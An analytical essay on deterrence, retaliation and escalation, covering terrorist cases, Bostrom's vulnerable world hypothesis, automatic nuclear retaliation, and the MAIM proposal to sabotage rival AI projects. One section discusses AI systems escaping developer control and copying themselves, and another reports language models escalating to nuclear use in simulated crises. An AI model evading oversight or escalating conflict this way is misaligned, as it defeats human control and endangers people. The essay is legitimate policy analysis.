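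Asahara and his followers behaved as if punishment mattered to them. The five men who released the sarin had getaway drivers and an antidote. Asahara hid in a concealed space in one of the cult's buildings until the police found him two months later. The cult had also destroyed most of its sarin in January 1995, after a newspaper reported that police had found traces of it near the main compound. It had to make more in a hurry for the subway attack, and the poor quality of that batch probably saved many lives.

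Yet fear of the police also helped prompt the attack. Aum's leaders learned that a police raid was imminent and hoped that chaos in the capital would delay it. They expected to lose heavily if they waited, so they had more to gain by attacking. A government that plans to shut down such a group would do better not to warn it.

Nobody can say whether an earlier and clearer threat would have deterred Aum Shinrikyo, because Japan never made one. In 1989 members of the cult murdered a lawyer who was campaigning against it, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the cult. The police had charged nobody with either crime by the time of the Tokyo subway attack in March 1995, partly because they were wary of investigating a religious organisation, so the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara,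 had good reason to expect to go unpunished.

Some of Asahara's followers might have responded to an offer. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor who released sarin on one of the trains, confessed after his arrest and testified against the others. Prosecutors did not ask for the death penalty, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

### The Palm Springs bombing

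On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, 25, blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Bartkus believed it was wrong to bring people into the world without their consent. The FBI called the bombing an act of terrorism.

It is hard to think of a threat that could have stopped the bomber. He wanted to die, led no group, and had no political demand that a government could grant or refuse. A lawsuit or a fine would not have deterred him either. His bomb was not a mass-casualty weapon, but someone with the same outlook and a dangerous pathogen would be just as hard to deter.

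Even Bartkus seems to have had help. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a Washington state man who shared Bartkus's views, with sending him chemicals for explosives. Park flew to Poland four days after the bombing, which suggests that he wanted to avoid prison. He died in custody in June, before trial. If the prosecutors were right, the police might have prevented the attack by dissuading Park or noticing his purchases, although nothing would have dissuaded Bartkus himself.

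According to court papers, Bartkus had also asked an AI chat program about explosives. Generous, Cook and Pruet argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) that AI is reducing the talent, materials and time needed to create a serious threat, though in late 2025 they did not think it yet let small groups endanger a whole country. But an attacker who can get technical advice from AI needs fewer accomplices, which leaves a government fewer people to threaten or bribe. If the plot in the earlier example no longer needs a technician, its chance of going ahead rises from 22 to 36 percent.

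### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if people who accept death or have nothing to lose could easily destroy a city. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard also found a way to make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, using only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

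In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the idea. If the government banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Confiscating every battery and pane of glass would take years. In Bostrom's pessimistic version, society breaks down entirely. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance, with summary executions and large rewards for informants.

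The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He thinks a small fraction of any large population would blow up a city if they could, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. His list also includes extortionists, whom punishment might well deter because they want to live to spend the money. For the rest, he thinks deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every offender.

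Suppose, for illustration, that a million people are able to carry out an attack that would kill thousands, and one in 10,000 of them is willing. That makes 100 would-be attackers. If threats of punishment deter 95 percent of them, which would be a remarkable success for any criminal law, five still attack. Harsher threats would not stop those five, because they accept death or have nothing to lose.

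If a government could cut the number of people able to attack from a million to 1,000, and one in 10,000 were willing, the expected number of attackers would fall to 0.1 even without deterrence. Deterring 95 percent of those willing would reduce it to 0.005, or about a 1 in 200 chance of an attack. Deterrence at that rate divides the expected number of attackers by 20 whether a million people are capable or 1,000, but it comes close to preventing attacks altogether only when few people are capable.

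| People able to attack | Expected attackers without deterrence | Expected attackers if threats deter 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

If 0.005 is an annual probability, it still adds up to about a 22 percent chance of at least one attack over 50 years.

The danger posed by five attackers depends on what they can do. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five moderately skilled people a year. If the result is one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen, a single successful group could kill billions with one release.

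For this reason he expects little benefit from making people less inclined to destroy things. He estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed to bring down civilization is unknown but lies between one and 10,000, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely to contain it. Halving the attackers to 5,000 then reduces the chance of disaster only from 100 to about 92 percent. Deterring 95 percent of them reduces it to about 67 percent, which is a worthwhile reduction but much smaller than the share of attackers deterred.

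Nobody knows how many people cannot be deterred. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data. As a rough comparison, the intifada produced 150 suicide attackers in just over five years from a population of about 3.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, or some 43 per million. Those attackers had a political cause and organisations behind them, and most might have refused to destroy a city. But the number willing to die in an attack varied greatly, because suicide attacks on Israelis stopped almost completely after the uprising ended. Benmelech and his co-authors concluded that such campaigns begin and end mainly for political reasons. Settling a conflict may therefore reduce the number of undeterrable people more than threats can, though it would do nothing about people like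 Bartkus.

The arithmetic also assumes that people able to attack are no more willing to do so than anyone else. But someone who wanted to kill many people might train as a biologist to do it. If one such person joined the 1,000, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.1 to 1.1, and threats might not affect him. Bostrom suggests screening people who apply to work in the most sensitive laboratories, which could help while a technology still requires special skills and equipment. Screening is imperfect, since the FBI's main suspect in the anthrax letters was a trusted scientist at an Army laboratory.

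Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that an equivalent of easy nuclear weapons doesn't exist, but he does not claim that one does. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view, that such a discovery is extremely unlikely, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". He says he believed it for most of his life but now takes the other possibility seriously, partly because experts have been wrong about such discoveries before. For example, Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

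If such a discovery did spread, Bostrom thinks only "preventive policing" could cope with it, meaning surveillance close enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, monitored by an AI system. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He says almost nothing about the dangers, which he considers well known. The obvious danger is that whoever controlled the system could use it to crush any opposition. That would be a very serious risk to take for protection against a technology that may never exist, so it makes more sense to begin by restricting the few materials and skills already known to be dangerous.

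### AI systems outside human control

An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might be even harder to deter than a suicidal person. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful system like this would have different motives from a human enemy and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". It would have no body to imprison and no relatives to threaten. If it could copy itself to other computers, as some research suggests future systems may be able to do, shutting down one copy would do it little harm.

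The system could still have something to lose if it pursued a goal, and in principle a government could threaten that goal, as Trager and Zagorcheva proposed doing with terrorists. But the government would first have to find out what the goal was, which is difficult even when developers can still examine the system. It would also have to promise to leave the system alone if the system complied, and few governments would want to keep that promise. The developers are much easier to threaten because they have money, careers and liberty to lose, but a threat against them has to work before the system escapes.

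## How retaliation can widen a war or hit the wrong party

The fourth premise of retaliation is that carrying out the threat does no more harm than it prevents. A government that threatens retaliation before an attack may find afterwards that following through would only add to its losses, which game theorists call a commitment problem.

Suppose an attack does 100 units of damage to a country. If its government retaliates, the attacker will strike again and do another 200, but if it holds back, the country will suffer no further damage. The government is then better off holding back, even if it had threatened to retaliate, and an attacker who foresees this will not believe the threat. *Herman Kahn* (John Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of excerpts from the RAND strategist's books, includes his remark that once a president's anger had cooled, revenge might seem less sensible than "trying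 to make the best of a bad situation".

A government may retaliate anyway to protect its reputation. Suppose retaliating does it 20 units of harm but removes a 30 percent chance of a later attack that would do 100. Retaliation then prevents 30 units of expected harm, a net gain of 10. This reasoning makes sense after a limited attack by a weak enemy. After an all-out nuclear exchange there would be little left to protect, so strategists looked for ways to retaliate that didn't depend on the victim's decision.

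### Automatic retaliation

In 1960, Kahn took this idea to its extreme with an imaginary "Doomsday Machine", described in a passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014). Sensors across the United States would report nuclear explosions to a computer. If, say, five bombs went off, the computer would set off a device that killed everyone on Earth. Because this would happen automatically, no enemy could hope that the president would be too afraid to retaliate.

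Kahn invented the Doomsday Machine to show what was wrong with it. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. The machine did well on the first few criteria, but a single failure would kill everybody before anyone could intervene. He also imagined the United States publishing a list of forbidden Soviet acts and using the machine to enforce it. The Soviets would then rush to build a machine and publish a list of their own, and each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side's machine.

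A less destructive automatic system involves the same trade-off. Suppose a country faces a 1 percent chance of nuclear attack each year. An automatic system would cut this to 0.1 percent but add a 0.5 percent chance each year of firing by mistake, so the total chance of war would fall from 1 to 0.6 percent. If the chance of attack were only 0.3 percent and the system also cut it by nine-tenths, the total would rise from 0.3 to 0.53 percent. Automatic retaliation therefore makes sense only if an attack is fairly likely, which is most often the case in a crisis, when a false alarm is also most dangerous.

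The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system in the 1980s with Perimeter, which had special missiles that could send launch orders directly to the silos, bypassing the normal chain of command. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that Soviet leaders first had to issue a preliminary command. A reserve command post could then order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the main military command post were gone.

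Sources disagree about whether a person had to make the final decision to launch Soviet missiles. Blair (1993) described a "doomsday machine" that could launch thousands of warheads automatically. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), one Soviet general said his country had abandoned the automatic trigger as too dangerous and unreliable, while several other officials said it existed but was only for crises. Podvig cites Soviet documents suggesting that leaders discussed an automatic mode but never used it. These documents are better evidence than the officials' memories, though the surviving record is fragmentary.

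Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. In an interview published by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson argued that its purpose was to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. If radar showed incoming missiles, they might have ten minutes to decide whether to fire. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether the alarm was real, knowing that someone would retaliate if they died. But they kept the system secret, so it could not deter the Americans. According to Podvig, a proposal to tell the adversary whenever the automatic mode was on won too little support.

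### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), he pointed out that nobody believes a man who threatens to drown himself and his companion by tipping over their boat, but if he starts rocking it, the companion has to take the danger seriously. A government can create a similar risk by sending troops to a disputed place where fighting might escalate even if both sides tried to contain it.

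The risk has to be small because both sides share it. Schelling gave the example of a 1 percent chance of disaster for each week that the enemy refuses to comply. Over ten weeks the chance grows to nearly 10 percent, which may be more than the side making the threat can bear.

Schelling's argument also reveals a weakness in calculated ambiguity. He warned that "keeping the enemy guessing" can fail if the threatener can still choose whether to strike back, because the enemy may guess that he would rather not. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of a nuclear reprisal deterred a biological attack. That chance is more believable if it comes from events that neither side fully controls, but those events could then cause a war that neither side wants.

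### Escalation between nuclear-armed states

Retaliation escalates when each side answers the other's last move with a stronger one. The closest cases come from Kashmir, where India has repeatedly retaliated against nuclear-armed Pakistan for attacks by militants it accused Pakistan of supporting. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police. India bombed a site in Pakistan, and Pakistan responded with air strikes and shot down an Indian jet. India's air defences also shot down an Indian helicopter by mistake. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists. India's missile strikes on 7 May began four days of fighting in which the two countries attacked each other's air bases.

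Neither country used nuclear weapons, and both crises ended within days, so retaliation against a nuclear power need not end in catastrophe. But the fighting escalated much further in 2025 than in 2019, even though the attack that led to it killed fewer people. A government that had lost thousands of citizens would find it harder to stop.

Fear can also drive escalation. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that accidents lead to war only by triggering decisions, such as the decision to strike first for fear that the rival is about to. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined how such fears might multiply as each side worries about what the other fears. Retaliation for a terrorist attack could start this process if a rival mistook the first missiles for an attempt to disarm it.

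### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party's attack sets two states against each other. The attacker would often use a false flag, making the attack look like someone else's work. In a 2023 paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on non-state actors and nuclear escalation, the policy researcher Anna Péczeli traces the term "catalytic war" to a 1962 article by Donald Kobe. Many scholars doubted that any state would try to start such a war, because discovery would bring serious retaliation. Better warning systems and direct lines between Washington and Moscow also made success less likely. Péczeli notes that the risk of discovery and retaliation might not deter a group that wanted chaos and did not care about its own survival.

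No one has ever started a nuclear war by tricking one country into attacking another. The nearest thing to a documented case came in 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had them too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* recounts this episode and describes worse hypothetical ones. In one, someone floods social media during a crisis with fake satellite images of a country's missile launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first. The rival would have to start a war without confirming the images through its own intelligence, which is possible but unlikely.

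False flags are easier to stage in cyberspace. Hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Researchers exposed the forgery within weeks, and Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence. A government that had retaliated at once might have hit North Korea by mistake.

### Attackers who want retaliation

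A provocation is an attack meant to draw retaliation, which might bring the attacker recruits, trap his enemy in an expensive war, or start the cataclysm that some millenarian groups hope for. Retaliation then counts as a gain in the expected-cost inequality. If he values the attack itself at 10 and the retaliation at 40, a 35 percent chance of retaliation raises his expected gain from 10 to 24, and a more credible threat would raise it further.

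Osama bin Laden boasted in 2004 that he was "bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy" by luring it into distant wars. He may have claimed this strategy only in hindsight. Nelly Lahoud, who studied the papers that American troops took from his house in 2011, concluded that he had not expected the United States to invade Afghanistan. The wars that followed September 11 killed far more people than the attacks did, whether or not he planned them.

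A group could also arrange for retaliation to set off a further attack. *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (Ackerman, 2019) describes a scenario in which a faction of the Pakistani Taliban has stolen three nuclear weapons and the United States knows roughly where the faction's leaders are. Bombing the leaders might destroy the weapons. But if they have told their followers to use the weapons if they are killed, the bombing would cause the attack it was meant to prevent. The president would have to decide whether to bomb without knowing what orders the leaders had given, or whether they only wanted to bargain.

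### The cost of a mistake

Suppose investigators are right 90 percent of the time when they blame a nuclear-armed state for an attack. If the victim always retaliates, one retaliation in ten starts a war with an innocent state.

Suppose also that retaliating against the guilty state prevents later attacks that would have killed 200,000 people, while attacking an innocent one starts a war that kills 10 million. With a 90 percent chance of hitting the right state, retaliation on average saves 0.9 × 200,000 = 180,000 lives and causes 0.1 × 10 million = 1 million deaths. Investigators would have to be right about 98 percent of the time for the lives saved to equal the lives lost. Even that figure is too low, because a guilty nuclear power can also hit back.

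If someone may have planted evidence, an obvious trail can be a reason to doubt that the suspect is guilty. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the suspected state is guilty and a 5 percent chance that someone has framed it. Suppose also that a guilty state, trying to hide its role, would leave an obvious trail only 10 percent of the time, while someone framing it would always leave one. If investigators find an obvious trail, the chance that the state is guilty falls to 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.05), or about 66 percent.

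Waiting for better evidence would prevent some mistakes, but it weakens the threat. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if punished. If the victim acts on its first findings, the attacker might face a 90 percent chance of being identified and, once identified, a 50 percent chance of being punished. His expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, which is more than he would gain. If the victim waits until it is nearly certain, it might identify him only 40 percent of the time. Public anger may have faded by then, so it might punish him in only 20 percent of those cases. His expected loss falls to 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8, which is less than he would gain, so he attacks.

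The United States tried both quick retaliation and slower legal action against Libya. In April 1986 it bombed the country ten days after an explosion at a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. The bombing did not end Libyan terrorism and may have provoked more. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. Suspicion first fell on a Palestinian group with links to Iran, but in 1991 prosecutors charged two Libyans. After years of UN sanctions, Libya handed the men over in 1999 and later agreed to pay the families up to $2.7 billion. Some people still doubt that Libya was responsible, but a quick reprisal based on the early suspicion might have started a war with Iran.

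### Faster decisions and fabricated evidence

AI could leave leaders less time to check the evidence if it speeds up warfare, or if they rely on software that gives quick answers. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

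To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model what had happened. In two games, GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that a single accident turned its choice into all-out nuclear war. It had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. These results do not show how human leaders would behave. The deadlines also came with different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot.

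AI advice can also be inconsistent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 76 crises, and asked each version of each question five times. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of the answers recommended threatening or, less often, using nuclear weapons. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts. A leader who asked only once might not learn that the same model could have given different advice.

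Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that they have good reason to mean it, since voters distrust AI and authoritarian rulers dislike sharing power. This is convincing about the launch order itself, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) cautions that keeping a human in the loop may not solve the whole problem. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show a Soviet missile attack, and a person who trusted such a display could make the same mistake as a machine.

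Governments may also be tempted to automate retaliation because it makes their threats more believable. In survey experiments, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found that members of the public considered automated nuclear threats more credible than threats that left the decision to people. It found weaker evidence that automated threats were more effective, and making them had drawbacks for the government.

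There is less research on whether fabricated evidence could start a war. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real. Neither government appears to have acted on it. Péczeli thinks that it is still very hard to break into nuclear command systems but easy to spread false videos, and that such videos would be most dangerous when leaders were already under pressure to retaliate.

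### Hotlines, shared evidence and staged responses

A hotline lets a government deny an attack, or explain an accident, before its rival responds. Indian and Pakistani generals used one to arrange the ceasefire in May 2025. In 1960 Schelling also wanted rivals to plan how they would stand down from high alert together, because whichever side did so first would be vulnerable. Many of today's nuclear rivals have no such arrangements. A hotline is less useful for settling who is to blame, because a guilty government would deny responsibility too.

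Shared forensics could help with that. A suspected state could let foreign scientists test samples from its stockpiles, or both sides could send evidence to a neutral laboratory. A refusal would be suspicious but not conclusive, because an innocent state might have other secrets to protect. Commercial satellite images are easier to share, and independent researchers can check them in public.

In a staged response, the victim begins with penalties it can reverse, such as sanctions, and uses force only if the evidence becomes strong enough. A mistake at the first stage is then much less likely to start a war. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example expects a 0.9 chance of being identified and, if identified, a 0.8 chance of facing sanctions that would make him lose 20. His expected loss from the sanctions is 14.4. He also expects to lose 8 from later, heavier punishment, so his total expected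 loss is 22.4, which exceeds his gain of 10. A staged response would not deter an attacker who stood to gain 30, but the threat of immediate retaliation would, because its expected loss is 45.

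## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme

Even a staged response comes after an attack. A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenceless could not wait that long, because by then it might be unable to hit back. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in response to this worry. Under MAIM, states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

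### The bid for dominance and the threat against it

A bid for dominance is a project that would put one state's AI so far ahead that no rival could resist it. Hendrycks and colleagues think other states would feel threatened however the project turned out. If the developers kept control of the AI, their government could use it to invent weapons that make other countries' nuclear forces ineffective. If they lost control, the AI might endanger everybody.

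They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In their illustration, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of work would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Rivals would respond by climbing a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

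1. **Espionage** against the developer's staff, devices and offices.
2. **Covert sabotage**, such as spoiling a training run so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. **Open cyberattacks** on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. **Physical strikes** on the same targets, which the authors think governments would probably not need.
5. **Wider hostilities**, including threats to things unconnected with AI.

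Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that states are already in this position, whether or not they realise it. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres, which missiles can destroy and spies can penetrate. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

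They also think governments would have to maintain the arrangement. Governments would explain to each other what they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that both stayed vulnerable. Inspections would help them avoid attacking a data centre that only ran consumer services. AI systems might eventually do the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

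### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would act before a rival had the dangerous AI, whereas mutual assured destruction lets a state keep its nuclear weapons as long as it doesn't use them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

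MAIM mixes methods that nuclear strategists usually keep apart. Threatening to wreck a project is deterrence by denial, because it makes the project less likely to succeed. Wrecking it is prevention. Only the top of the escalation ladder, where governments threaten things unconnected with AI, is clearly deterrence by punishment.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason for acting early. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

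(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's means of retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the fixed cost of acting. If I is 5, D is 1,000 and π is 0.1, the prize has to exceed 9,050, so almost nobody would strike. The paper assumes that a state which won the AI race, and kept control of its AI, would dominate its rivals completely. They would have no second strike, so the fear of D could not restrain the winner. On that assumption, deterrence has to work before the race is over.

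Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a project is just as likely to fail if nobody knows who sabotaged it. This is true of denial, but the victim may still want revenge, and may blame the wrong country if it can't identify the saboteur. Training runs also often go wrong by themselves, so a developer might mistake secret sabotage for a software fault and lose time without learning that it had crossed a rival's red line.

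### Seeing what a rival is doing

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments could not watch each other's AI closely enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to see and may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to report, or at one of many laboratories they were not watching closely. A spy close enough to measure a rival's progress can also steal its technology, so the rival may not tolerate the spying.

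These failures could lead a government to miss a real bid for dominance or to attack a harmless project. Suppose 5 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the others. They would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the sabotage would hit the wrong target.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to accept inspections. They are right about the race, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage has an extra reason to act on a doubtful report, because ignoring it would make the threat less believable.

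Inspections would help only if inspectors could tell what an AI project was for. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat MAIM as a form of arms control and point out that nuclear inspectors relied heavily on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for instance, they used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No equivalent test exists for whether an AI system will be harmful. David Abecassis describes another problem in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

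### Where to draw the line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and conclude that MAIM lacks, or may lack, all of them. For example, they point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI development has no equally clear event, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

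Abecassis thought an intelligence recursion was about the latest point at which a rival could react, and perhaps too late. A model built to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can improve it further after training in ways they didn't foresee. He proposed drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres.

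Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could begin with a vague warning and make it clearer through talks, or through mild sabotage if talks failed.

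The comparison with the power grid is not very close, because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a laboratory can automate its research gradually. One that gave AI systems 60 percent of its research, then 80, then 95, might never appear to cross a line. Limits on chips would be easier to check because inspectors can count chips. But they would also restrict commercial AI that threatens nobody, so governments would find them harder to accept.

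### Whether delay is enough

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try to complete it.

Suppose a successful AI project would be worth 100 to a government and attempting it uses resources worth 5. If failure brings no further loss, the attempt is worth making unless sabotage works at least 95 percent of the time. If a government whose project is sabotaged also loses another 50, for example from sanctions or attacks on other assets, that threshold falls to about 63 percent, where the expected gain of 37 equals the expected loss (5 + 0.63 × 50 ≈ 37). Punishment can make up for unreliable sabotage, but it also makes a wider war more likely.

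MIRI's essay argues that sabotage probably could not come near 95 percent. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a saved copy if something goes wrong. Chips are spread across many sites with different operators, who can switch off the power when an attack begins. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down.

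Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it kept going after repeated warnings and mild attacks, other governments would know much more about its intentions.

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project to avoid domination doesn't have to stop the project for good, as long as it can keep the gap small. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in early 2025. If sabotage then delayed the US project by six months and China's lost no time, the US lead would disappear. But the saboteur may have to repeat the sabotage many times, and its rival will probably retaliate with sabotage of its own.

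### Past attacks on weapons programmes

The history of nuclear programmes offers some evidence about how long sabotage and bombing can delay a determined government.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack had prompted Saddam Hussein to replace hesitant earlier work with a determined, secret weapons programme. Ten years after the raid Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb, and the 1991 Gulf War did more to stop it than the raid had. Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor in 2007 worked better. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, though it had depended on North Korean help and was fighting a civil war from 2011.

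Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. According to the MIRI essay, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, but in July the Pentagon put it at one to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium, and any that survived might let Iran recover faster than the damage to buildings suggested. The United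 States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, which interrupted any rebuilding and made it impossible to measure how long the first attacks alone would have delayed the programme.

The evidence from Iran is mixed on deterrence, as it is on delay. American and Israeli leaders had threatened to bomb its nuclear programme for about twenty years. Iran still built thousands of centrifuges and enriched uranium almost to weapons grade, but American intelligence agencies judged in early 2025 that it was not building a bomb. The threats may have helped to keep Iran from taking that last step while doing little to stop the earlier ones. Deterring only the last step would be a poor result for AI if that step took only weeks.

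These cases suggest that an attack usually delays a programme by months or a few years, and that the target often hides or buries what it rebuilds, whereas MAIM needs openness. An AI project's hardware may be harder to replace, because few factories can make the most advanced chips, but its model is easier to restore, because the developer can keep copies outside the data centre.

Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The closest parallel to MAIM may be the cyber sabotage of North Korean missile tests that, according to The New York Times, President Obama ordered in 2014. North Korea already had nuclear weapons by then. Some of the tests failed, perhaps for other reasons, but by the end of 2017 North Korea had tested missiles that could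 reach the United States.

### Sabotaging a nuclear power

The RAND researchers warned that a government might attack too early because it had misjudged its rival's progress, and they called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Wildeford and Delaney think fear of retaliation could prevent the sabotage altogether. They note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and the Pentagon still endorses that review's policy on nuclear use. China therefore has to consider the possibility of nuclear retaliation before it attacks an American data centre.

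Suppose China's leaders would count American domination as a loss of 500 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, and see a 20 percent chance that an American project will lead to domination. Stopping the project is worth 0.2 × 500 = 100 to them, so they should not attack if they think the risk of nuclear war is above 10 percent, even if the attack is certain to work. If they became certain that domination was coming, they would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. A threat of sabotage would therefore be least believable early on, when it could do the most good, and would become more believable as the danger of war grew.

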